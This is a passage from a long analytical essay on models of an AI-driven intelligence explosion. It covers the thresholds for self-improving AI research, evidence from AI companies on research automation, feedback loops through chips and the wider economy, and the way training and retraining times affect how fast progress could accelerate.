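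The fitted curve also implies an implausibly high level of automation. In METR's sample, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. The Pareto tail leaves about 12% of the hours in tasks longer than 16 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon should be able to do 88% of research. Anthropic's count, described below, is far lower. This mismatch doesn't refute the estimate, because only the growth rate enters r_C, but it suggests that length isn't all that makes research tasks hard for AI. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context, and much research differs in all three ways.

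### How far each ratio is from failing

The next table changes the inputs and leaves everything else at Tadepalli's baseline.

| Change | r_E | r_C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| σ = 0 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| k = 0.52 | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| σ = 0 and k = 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days, as over 2019–2025 | 1.07 | 2.3 |
| σ = 0 and the slower horizon trend | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Research effort grows by 1.15 log points a year | 0.80 | 2.6 |
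| Equal weights on the four efficiency estimates | 0.92 | 3.45 |

The capability-ratio result holds under each change made alone, including setting σ or k to the lowest value in Tadepalli's ranges. It fails if both low values are right, and if only one is, a slower horizon trend could still overturn it. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent horizon growth at about tenfold a year and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computing power.

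The efficiency ratio falls below one if efficiency grows by less than 0.86 log points a year, only about 7% below the estimate of 0.92. That estimate is an average of four others, with half the weight on the fall in running costs. Weighting all four equally gives 0.79, which is low enough to remove the explosion. The condition is a threshold, and the best estimate happens to be very close to it, although Tadepalli describes efficiency progress as "on the knife-edge".

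For the shortfalls in the table, falling short on capability would delay progress more than falling short on efficiency. Assuming the same λ and starting pace as in the earlier tables, and growth that follows the long-run formula from the first day, a thousandfold gain in A takes 8.9 months at the baseline, 12 months with equal weights on the efficiency estimates, and 23 months with σ at zero and k at 0.52.

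### Which input decides the outcome

Tadepalli also drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges meant to span the published evidence. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency ratio, r_E, and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability ratio, r_C. Both ratios exceed one in 49% of the draws. Only r_E is one or less in 37%, only r_C in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to give a precise probability.

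The median r_C in these draws is 2.01, compared with 3.45 at baseline. The baseline values of σ and k are both in the upper half of their ranges, so the best estimate makes capability look safer than the full range of inputs does.

Tadepalli ranked the inputs by how much of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome would disappear, on average, if someone learned one input exactly. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%, compared with 11% for the growth of research effort and only 2% each for σ and k. Learning everything except efficiency progress would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from combinations of efficiency progress with the other inputs, since those inputs can't produce an explosion if efficiency grows too slowly. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

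The figure for σ is only 2% because efficiency has the lower ratio in 80% of the draws, so the capability inputs seldom determine the outcome. If better data put r_E safely above one, the remaining uncertainty would be about capability, and σ and k would matter a great deal. The ranking also comes from a model without experiments, and adding them would create another way for a low elasticity to stop the acceleration.

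The same asymmetry applies to any attempt to slow progress. In this model, lowering r_E always weakens long-run acceleration, but lowering r_C has no long-run effect until r_C has fallen by 69%, to the level of r_E.

### What AI companies report

Counting automated research tasks directly would avoid relying on task lengths. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) comes closest to this. The company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Its AI, Claude, then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation.

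The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that AI led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

The r_C that the formula gives for these figures depends heavily on what counts as automated. If AI-led work counts, the human share fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, or 0.58 log points a year. With the baseline σ and growth in research effort, that gives an r_C of 1.7. Attributing only 46% of the change to software, as in the horizon calculation, lowers r_C to 0.8. If only full autonomy counts, the human share hasn't fallen and r_C is zero.

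AI-led work still needs supervisors, but an automated task in the model needs no people. Two observations six months apart also can't establish a trend. Tadepalli considered the data but couldn't use them, because Anthropic published only the totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents run. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, the total-labour limit on research effort would be 4.1 times what the people could supply alone. But running time is a poor measure of how much an agent gets done. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress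 to rise more slowly than its usage figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic believes both multiples overstate the real gain.

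The code figure gives some evidence about σ. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that σ between code and their other work is zero. Even if coding became instant, they could do only twice as much other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is hard to explain if σ is zero, unless much of the new code is worth little. Kwa (2026) applied several standard task models and concluded that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if each line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. One comment on Kwa's note describes a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

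People at Anthropic still choose the problems and judge the results, which the company describes as a single-digit percentage of the work. If 5% stayed human forever, research effort could rise by a factor of 20 at σ = 0 and 2,200 at σ = 0.61. To look for signs that this share might shrink too, Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. The best model of November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. The models improved, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgement than people, because it used only moments when the person had chosen badly.

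Estimates of how much higher productivity speeds up overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling the speed of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain Anthropic observes, or a fortyfold gain if the observed gain is fourfold. Redwood Research's own guess is that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. If the speed of progress follows a power law in productivity, these estimates imply exponents of 0.19 and 0.43. Making researchers ten times as fast would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 under Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 under Redwood Research's.

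METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside measurement of the pace of AI progress, based on eleven weeks of work with internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

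The task model should predict a doubled pace of research, so an observed doubling can help test the model but can't replace its inputs. If AI caused the whole doubling, research effort rose fourfold with λ at 0.5, or tenfold with λ at 0.3. Either rise could have come from cheaper AI labour or from a larger share of automated tasks. Telling these two causes apart would require a fixed list of tasks, weighted by the hours people used to spend on each and rated repeatedly by the same standard. It would also require data on the cost of running AI on the tasks it could already do.

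## Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Most of the calculations so far hold the stock of chips fixed, but AI companies keep buying chips, and each generation does more work per dollar. AI can speed up both trends by doing chip research and by earning the money that pays for chips. Forethought gives a rough 50% chance that software feedback alone would make AI progress accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human limits. The estimate rises to 75% if AI also takes over chip research and to 90% if robots build the chips.

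### Two fading loops can accelerate together

Davidson and colleagues model the economy as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in another more productive. Two sectors, software and chip research, are enough to show the main result.

AI labour is C·A, so chips that do 1% more work per dollar add as much AI labour as software that is 1% more efficient. Let f_S be the share of software research tasks that AI does, and f_H the share of chip (hardware) research tasks. Let β_S and β_H be the difficulty exponents of the two fields. If λ = 1 and tasks combine with σ = 1, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f_S percent in software and f_H percent in chips.

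Suppose AI does 80% of software research and 10% of chip research, β_S is 1, and β_H is 0.2. Either loop alone would fade, because AI's share of the research is less than β in both (0.8 < 1 and 0.1 < 0.2).

If chips improve by 1% a year, software growth settles at 4% a year. AI labour then grows by 5%, which raises software research effort by 4% and offsets the growing difficulty. Software growth of 4% in turn supports chip improvement of 4% a year. At those rates, AI labour grows by 8% and chip research effort by 0.8%, which matches the growth in difficulty (0.2 times 4%). One round of feedback therefore raises chip improvement from 1% to 4% a year, and a second would raise it to 16%.

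When AI does 50% of software research and 5% of chip research, chip growth of 1% supports software growth of 1%. That software growth supports chip growth of only a third of a percent, so both then slow down.

When each loop fades alone, they accelerate together if

f_S · f_H > (β_S − f_S)(β_H − f_H)

The left side is the strength of the spillovers between the sectors, and the right side is the diminishing returns left over in each sector after AI's contribution to its own progress. In the accelerating example the two sides are 0.08 and 0.02. Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives a simpler form:

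f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Loops therefore add up, as Forethought also finds, so a software loop at 0.8 needs only another 0.2 from elsewhere.

### Adding the rest of the economy

Output provides two more routes. AI that does ordinary work raises output, and so does AI that does research in other fields. If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, higher output buys more AI labour. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth is

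f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The subscript Y stands for producing goods and services, and the subscript A stands for general research outside software and chips, not software efficiency. Labour's share of national income is 1−α, and this α is unrelated to the weight on research labour in Davidson and Houlden's model.

Each term is the percentage by which AI labour eventually grows through one route when it starts out 1% larger:

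- f_Y: AI produces more goods and services, and the extra output buys chips.
- f_S/β_S: AI improves software, so each chip does more work.
- f_H/β_H: AI improves chips, so each dollar buys more computing power.
- f_A/((1−α)β_A): AI improves technology in general, which raises output and again buys chips. Dividing by labour's share accounts for the additional buildings and machines that a more productive economy acquires.

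If the terms add up to more than one, AI labour returns more than itself and growth keeps accelerating.

Davidson and colleagues set β_S to 1, β_H to 0.2 and β_A to 3.1. The table gives the share of tasks that AI has to do to reach the threshold, with labour's share at 60%. The other two columns show the results if chip research is harder.

| Where AI does the tasks | β_H = 0.2 | β_H = 0.4 | β_H = 1 |
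|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 29% | 50% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All sectors except chip research | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The low figure of 13% depends mainly on chip research, which has a coefficient of five. Production and software research each have a coefficient of one, and general research has about a half. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a chip research task has about ten times the effect of automating a production task. But under the condition's coefficients, it has five times the effect of automating a production task and roughly ten times the effect of automating a general research task.

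Automating all software research meets the threshold exactly because β_S is set to one. Fully automating production does too, because f_Y is then one. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion, from their review of the theory, that self-reproducing machines would sharply raise growth even without automated research, while automated research alone might not transform growth.

Below the threshold, growth can still be much faster than today. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles the long-run growth rate. With these coefficients and a steadily growing population, automating 12% would multiply the growth rate by about nine.

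#### Labour's share and duplicated research

Labour's share hardly matters. It appears only in the smallest term, and any value between 50% and 70% leaves the economy-wide threshold at 13%.

Duplication looks more serious because it replaces 1/β with λ/β in each research term. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 would raise the economy-wide threshold from 13% to 17% if the other numbers stayed the same.

But the values of β for chips and general research come from calculations that set λ to one, so changing λ requires re-estimating β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) repeats the calculations in an appendix with λ at 0.75. The measured productivity of chip research then declines by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which lowers β_H from about 0.2 to 0.15. The ratio λ/β_H stays at about five, and the threshold returns to 13%.

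### How good are the returns to chip research?

Davidson and colleagues take β_H and β_A from the published version of that study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). The working paper shows how the chip figure, β_H, was calculated. Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up research spending by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an "effective number of researchers". That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. Because this growth rate stayed steady while research effort rose, β_H is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2.

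In chip research, the difficulty of finding new ideas has therefore risen quickly per year but slowly per unit of progress. Research productivity has fallen so fast because companies added so many researchers and made so much progress.

The result depends on whose research is counted. On the narrowest industry-wide measure, research effort grew by 4.8% a year and β_H is 0.14. If only Intel's research is counted, effort grew by 13.6% a year and β_H is 0.39, close to the doubled value in the table. The Intel figure is less trustworthy because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and grew partly by displacing other firms.

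The output side is a bigger worry. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year instead of measuring growth year by year. If the counts had doubled every four years for the same research effort, β_H would be about 0.4. Transistor counts are also an imperfect measure of AI work per dollar, which is what matters for the feedback loop. Companies can increase AI work per dollar with better memory or designs specialised for AI, but a denser chip that costs much more to make increases it proportionally less than it increases the transistor count.

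To work as a forecast, the figure also has to hold for chips that nobody has designed yet. Forethought starts from returns of about 5 and makes several adjustments. Researchers' thinking may be only 60% of the input to chip research, with equipment and materials supplying the rest, which lowers the returns to 3. Better chips allow companies to train more capable models, which might double the returns to 6. Easy discoveries will run out, which reduces the estimate to 4, and Forethought lowers it further because experts warn that current chip technology is near its physical limits. Forethought still expects a value comfortably above one.

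None of these adjustments is a measurement, and the doubling for capability is particularly uncertain. But the economy-wide threshold stays below 30% even if returns fall to 1. In *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, written for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority about an earlier draft of Davidson and colleagues' work, Luk (2025) calculated that returns of 2 would raise the threshold to about 22%. The 13% figure is therefore fragile, but the claim that automating a minority of tasks would be enough is fairly robust to errors in β_H, as long as σ stays at one.

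#### General research

The estimate of β_A uses the same method for the whole American economy. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth slowed somewhat. The estimate is 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published version. Each productivity gain therefore makes the next one harder to achieve, and this effect is much stronger in the wider economy than in chips.

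Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes this reading of the data. It cites Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that the average American company produces about 50% more patents per research dollar than in 1977, although the data vary too much to establish a rise. Companies also produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The article concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity, partly because efficient companies no longer take market share from inefficient ones.

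If that is right, β_A mixes the difficulty of inventing with the difficulty of selling inventions. AI researchers could overcome the difficulty of inventing without making inventions much easier to sell, so the high value might still be the right one for predicting output. Either way, the thresholds barely depend on β_A. Cutting it from 3.1 to 1 lowers the economy-wide threshold only from 13% to 12%.

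### The six-year scenario

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. When the simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years. They call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calibration, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

At β_S = 1, fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would make software grow at a constant exponential rate. If the stock of chips also grows, the growth rate of software rises by the same percentage. For example, if human engineers and investors enlarged the effective stock of chips by 40% a year, the growth rate of software would rise by 40% each year. This is superexponential growth without a singularity, a class that Ord thinks other modellers have neglected. The 5% of automation elsewhere completes the feedback loop, because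 faster software growth then also speeds up the growth of chips.

Automation outside software contributes 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.54), or 0.33, so software has to contribute at least 0.67 for a singularity to occur. No singularity occurs if β_S exceeds about 1.5, or about 1.25 if β_H is 0.4.

The date changes long before that. The next table shows solutions to the growth equations for several values of β_S. Initially, software efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, chip performance per dollar by 0.35 and general productivity by 0.01. The human workforce and the share of output spent on chips stay constant, and ordinary capital adjusts immediately.

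| β_S | Time to a singularity |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 years |
| 1.2 | about 17 years |
| 1.4 | about a century |
| 1.5 | never |

Raising β_S from 1 to 1.2 more than triples the wait. This change corresponds to lowering the returns to software research from 1 to 0.83, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Software progress during the wait is less sensitive to β_S. With β_S at 1.2, software is still improving nearly four times as fast after ten years as at the start.

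An explosion is still possible if returns to software research are poor. If β_S is 2, a fully automated software sector supplies only half of what the condition requires, and automating 7.6% of the tasks in every other sector supplies the rest. The need for computing power in experiments also matters less here than it does with a fixed stock of chips, because the supply of computing power grows along with everything else.

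#### Can investment keep up?

The economic loop requires someone to pay for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in such models can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. The company spends that revenue on computing power for experiments, training and running AI, so the loop can speed up AI progress even if national output hardly changes. They think this loop is already active. More use of AI also generates more data to learn from, but the four-term condition does not include this link.

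For a while, a company can raise its spending on chips much faster than the economy grows, by attracting investment and taking a larger share of customers' budgets. In the model, chip spending is a constant share of output, so the model may understate growth in the early years. Once a company's spending is large relative to the economy, it can't keep increasing its share.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a financial limit on growth. Capital grows at most exponentially if companies can raise outside money only up to a fixed multiple of their capital, pay a positive rate for it, and earn profits that rise less than proportionally with capital. The growth of chip factories, electricity supply and the connections that carry data between chips can impose tighter limits.

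Such a limit would rule out the case in which chips produce a singularity by sustaining a software loop that would otherwise fade. With β_S at 1.25 and research fully automated, software's growth rate would instead settle at four times that of the effective chip stock. However, the finance argument can't show that the increasing returns behind Davidson and colleagues' explosion won't occur, because its assumption about profits already excludes them. The limits on factories and electricity don't have this problem, and planned construction gives some evidence of how quickly both can grow over the next few years.

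### When tasks hold each other back

All the thresholds so far assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is one. Under that assumption, AI labour can raise a sector's output without limit even if AI does only 5% of the sector's tasks. If σ is below one, weak links reduce the effect of each further increase in AI labour. Davidson and colleagues, following Jones and Tonetti, call this "endogenous dampening".

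If people permanently do a share h of a sector's tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies the sector's effective labour by at most h^(−1/(1−σ)). When AI does 13% of the tasks and people do the other 87%, this limit is 1.2 if σ is 0.3, 1.3 if σ is 0.5, and 16 if σ is 0.95. AI therefore produces a one-off gain instead of an explosion if its share of tasks stays at 13%.

Davidson and colleagues argue that an explosion remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The required speed follows from the human-task limit. For AI labour to keep the same effect as under the 13% condition, the share of tasks that people do has to fall by (1−σ) × 0.13% for every 1% rise in AI labour. Each time AI labour doubles, AI therefore has to take over about 6% of the remaining human tasks if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, about 4.5% if σ is 0.5, and about 9% if σ is zero.

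These figures are per doubling of AI labour, so the yearly pace of automation they require depends on how fast AI labour doubles. If it doubles every year, 6% per doubling is 6% a year. If it doubles every month, AI has to take over 54% of the remaining human tasks within a year, in every sector of the economy. As a singularity approaches, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, so the required pace of automation rises without limit. That is a demanding requirement, because the last human tasks may be the hardest to automate or the ones that law and custom protect.

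The requirement doesn't have to hold in every sector, though. At σ = 0.3, software and chip research can pass the threshold together if AI takes over about 8% of their remaining human tasks per doubling, even with no automation elsewhere. AI progress could then explode while hospitals, building sites and courts changed slowly.

#### The case for slow sectors

Economists who doubt a growth explosion mostly think that weak links will limit growth. Jones argues that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of those links, which delays the large gains. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports forecasts from Jones and Tonetti's work that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side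 takes bottlenecks.

Luk compares the 13% threshold with other pessimistic estimates. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise American productivity by a total of 0.7% over ten years, and William Nordhaus put a singularity on the order of a century away. Acemoglu's figure mainly counts savings on existing tasks, so it doesn't measure how strong a research loop would be. But it is a warning that a technology may reach little of the economy in its first decade. Luk cites Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

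Demand could also slow growth. Davidson and colleagues model what the economy can supply, not what people want to buy. Luk suggests that people may insist on human company and care, and spend a growing share of their income on them as other goods get cheaper. Measured output would then grow slowly even if AI could make everything else in abundance.

This is a stronger argument against explosive growth in national output than against explosive growth in AI. A preference for human nurses doesn't stop AI from designing chips. It could limit the money available for chips, but f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H can exceed one without the economic loop. Slow tasks could prevent an explosion in AI only if they are part of the research and manufacturing chain.

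Many steps in chip production could slow the feedback loop. A better chip design has no effect until a factory makes it, and new factories need machinery, clean rooms and power supplies that currently depend on people and slow physical processes. The condition assumes that chip improvements are available immediately, but in Ord's analysis the loop can reach a singularity only if the time each cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

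## Fixed costs and the time each AI generation takes

In most of the equations so far, a better algorithm increases AI labour immediately. In practice, a company usually has to train a new model first, which takes several months and a lot of computing power. The cost of that computing power stays the same however many copies of the model the company later runs. Some fixed costs strengthen the feedback loop and others weaken it, depending largely on whether the loop can reduce them.

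### Training once and running many copies

Erdil and Besiroglu's Epoch AI article *Train once, deploy many* (2025) starts from the fact that companies often train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Spending that much to educate one person would make no sense, because nobody can copy the person afterwards.

Let T be the computing power that goes into training and I the computing power that runs the finished model. The argument makes two assumptions. Doubling I doubles output, because the company can run twice as many copies. And multiplying T by x allows the company to divide I by x^c without losing output. Together they give:

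output ∝ I·T^c

The exponent c describes how well spending on training substitutes for spending on running the model. A company can train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run, or spend less on training and let the model attempt each task several times. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that c is around one, with substantial uncertainty.

A company that doubles its chips can double both T and I, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). That is a factor of 4 if c is 1, 2.8 if c is 0.5, and 2.1 if c is 0.1. Returns are increasing for any positive c, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value of c, though it assumes that prices stay the same as output grows.

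Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI makes the chips. K is the stock of chips and q is the share of them used for training:

dK/dt = (1−q)·K·T^c

dT/dt = q·K

The table gives the solution when half the chips do training, K and T both start at one, and the stock of chips initially grows by 0.5 log points a year.

| c | Time to a singularity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 3.1 years |
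| 0.5 | 5.4 years |
| 0.1 | 22 years |
| 0 | never |

The article's informal explanation is that T doubles whenever K doubles, which would double the growth rate at c = 1. This slightly overstates the effect, because T in the equations is the total training done so far. T therefore lags behind K, and each doubling of chips eventually raises the growth rate by only 41%. The model still reaches a singularity with this correction. Its assumptions that chips never wear out and that the economy reinvests everything it makes matter more.

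In practice, companies can trade training against running costs only over a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the trade-off only has to work within a fixed range of the ratio of T to I, because a growing company can raise both together. The trade-off still has to stop somewhere, because no model can produce a token (a word or part of one) with less than about one operation. If a token takes a trillion operations today and c is one, that limit is 40 doublings of chips away. The trade-off may stop sooner if further training no longer improves performance on the task.

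With a fixed stock of chips, c matters because it determines how much a gain in training efficiency increases AI labour. Doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling T, so it multiplies AI labour by 2^c. Any estimate of r based on training efficiency therefore has to be multiplied by c. The computer vision estimate stays at 1.07 if c is one, but drops below one if c is less than 0.93. Any separate reduction in the compute needed to run the AI would raise it again. Increasing returns to chips are therefore a safe conclusion, but the conclusion about the software loop can depend on whether c is 0.9 or 1.

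The feedback loop does shrink this fixed cost, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model.

### A fixed cost for each product line

In growth theory, the second-wave models, in which the variety of products grows with the population, include a fixed cost that works in the opposite direction. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains that each innovator in these models has to pay to develop a product and needs a monopoly to recover the money.

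Suppose opening a product line takes F hours of labour. If anyone can enter, people keep opening lines until the typical line is only just big enough to justify that labour, so the number of lines is roughly proportional to the labour force divided by F. *Resetting the innovation clock* (2025) uses free entry in this way to keep the number of developers per line constant. The result requires F to stay the same as the economy grows. If F rises by 0.1% for every 1% rise in the labour force, the number of lines rises by only about 0.9%.

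Call that power b (Jones writes β). Research effort per line then grows as the labour force to the power 1−b, and the effect of scale on growth disappears only at b = 1. For human populations it hardly matters whether b is exactly one. If the population grows by 1% a year and b is 0.9, effort per line takes almost 700 years to double. Automation could enlarge the research workforce much faster than that:

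| b | Effort per line after a millionfold rise in researchers |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.25 times the start |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 0.99 | 1.15 times |
| 0.9 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times |
| 0 | 1 million times |

In the AI feedback loop, spreading effort over more lines replaces λ with λ(1−b), so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ(1−b)−β). In the second-wave models, β is zero, as Romer assumed. Growth is then steady only if b is exactly 1, and any lower value leads to a singularity. When b is just below 1, however, the singularity takes a long time to arrive. If b is 0.99, λ is 0.5 and A initially doubles every month, it takes 24 years.

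If β is positive, the condition becomes an ordinary threshold. With Davidson and Houlden's central values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25), and with experiments left out, an explosion occurs if b is below 0.58.

There are reasons to doubt that b is close to one. If a growing range of products were the main constraint on growth, governments could speed up growth by restricting the range. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently shrinking variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of income. The paper argues that this suggests something else explains why growth has not accelerated. Severely diminishing returns to research would avoid the odd result, but the evidence for them is questionable, according to the paper.

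Within an AI company, b is probably low. One general-purpose model serves many uses, and each flagship model has the enormous fixed cost of a training run. A company with ten times as many researchers therefore wouldn't train ten times as many flagship models, and its research effort would stay concentrated.

Defenders of these growth theories have tried to remove the knife-edge. In *Robust endogenous growth*, Peretto (2018) presents a version in which steady exponential growth holds for a range of parameter values. In *Super-robust endogenous growth*, Massari and Peretto (2026) estimate a related model on data from many countries and find increasing returns to firms' knowledge. These results address the objection that a parameter must have one exact value, but they don't contradict Growiec's theorem, which concerns changes to the form of the equation. The data come from economies with human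 workers, so we can infer little from them about how many new product lines companies would open if AI labour multiplied a millionfold.

### Retraining from scratch

The fixed cost most likely to slow the self-improvement loop is generation time, which is the time from starting work on a better system to having that system do research. Suppose this takes 12 months, with nine months of research followed by a three-month training run that nobody can shorten. If researchers become ten times as fast, the cycle takes 3.9 months, about a threefold speed-up. Even if they become infinitely fast, the training run still takes three months, so the speed-up is only fourfold.

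The fourfold limit applies to the number of cycles in a year. Each cycle could still bring a larger improvement than the last.

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what happens if the training run can get shorter. Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. In the basic loop, that number is 1/(λ−β). His median guess is about five, but it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

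Retraining raises the number of doublings needed to make the whole cycle twice as fast from five to six. After five doublings, research is twice as fast, but the training run still takes as long as before. The company can halve the length of the run by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train faster instead of to train a better model.

If λ is one, five doublings correspond to an r of 1.25. The table converts other values in the same way. Its last column gives the r that would produce the same acceleration without retraining.

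| r | Doublings needed without retraining | With retraining | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| infinite (β = 0) | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

Retraining never moves r across the threshold, because adding one doubling to a finite number of doublings still gives a finite number. It has little effect when r is slightly above one, but a large effect on the most extreme scenarios.

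Davidson also built a spreadsheet in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long, and it gives much bigger delays. The table shows the months until capability becomes infinite, with r again calculated for λ = 1.

| r | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

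The initial doubling time also falls from 1.4 months in the top row to 0.5 in the bottom one, so comparing rows doesn't isolate the effect of r. Comparisons within a row avoid this problem. A 100-day run makes the explosion take about three times as long at every value of r, and a 30-day run makes it take two to two and a half times as long.

The two analyses differ because the first assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI does all the research. In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives suddenly, and new training adds to the 100 days of computing already used to train the existing model, so after 60 days the total effective training has risen only 1.6-fold. The spreadsheet also reserves half the computing power for retraining.

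The effect of retraining therefore depends less on r than on how long a training run takes when full automation arrives. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if a run still takes about three months, but that finishing that quickly is much more plausible if a run takes a month or less. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompting, could also speed up progress.

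Both analyses assume that halving the computing power in a run halves its duration. In an example from Forethought's companion article on automated research, training becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could then cut a two-month run to 20 days and still make the model ten times larger in effective terms. A second gain of the same size, used the same way, would cut the run to about a week. According to the article, retraining should delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as every run can be shorter than the one before.

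### When infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time

That last condition turns out to be decisive. The differential equation behind r lets every gain feed back at once, which amounts to assuming that generation time is zero. Ord instead treats progress as a series of separate cycles. Let τ_n be the duration of the nth cycle (Ord writes T) and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

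- τ_1 + τ_2 + τ_3 + … is finite
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite

Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite only after infinitely many cycles. Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if their durations have a finite sum. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below some ceiling however many cycles there are.

Large gains per cycle can't produce a singularity if the cycle times add up to infinity. Suppose A starts at one, the nth cycle takes 1/n years, and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. After four cycles, or just over two years, A has 620 digits. But it never becomes infinite in finite time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Now suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about 100 years, although its first thousand cycles add only 7.5 to A.

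The two timetables in this example are nearly identical for a long time. A thousand cycles take 7.5 years on the first and 7.3 years on the second.

#### Solomonoff's series with a floor

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI does the work of improving computers, and computing speed doubles in two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

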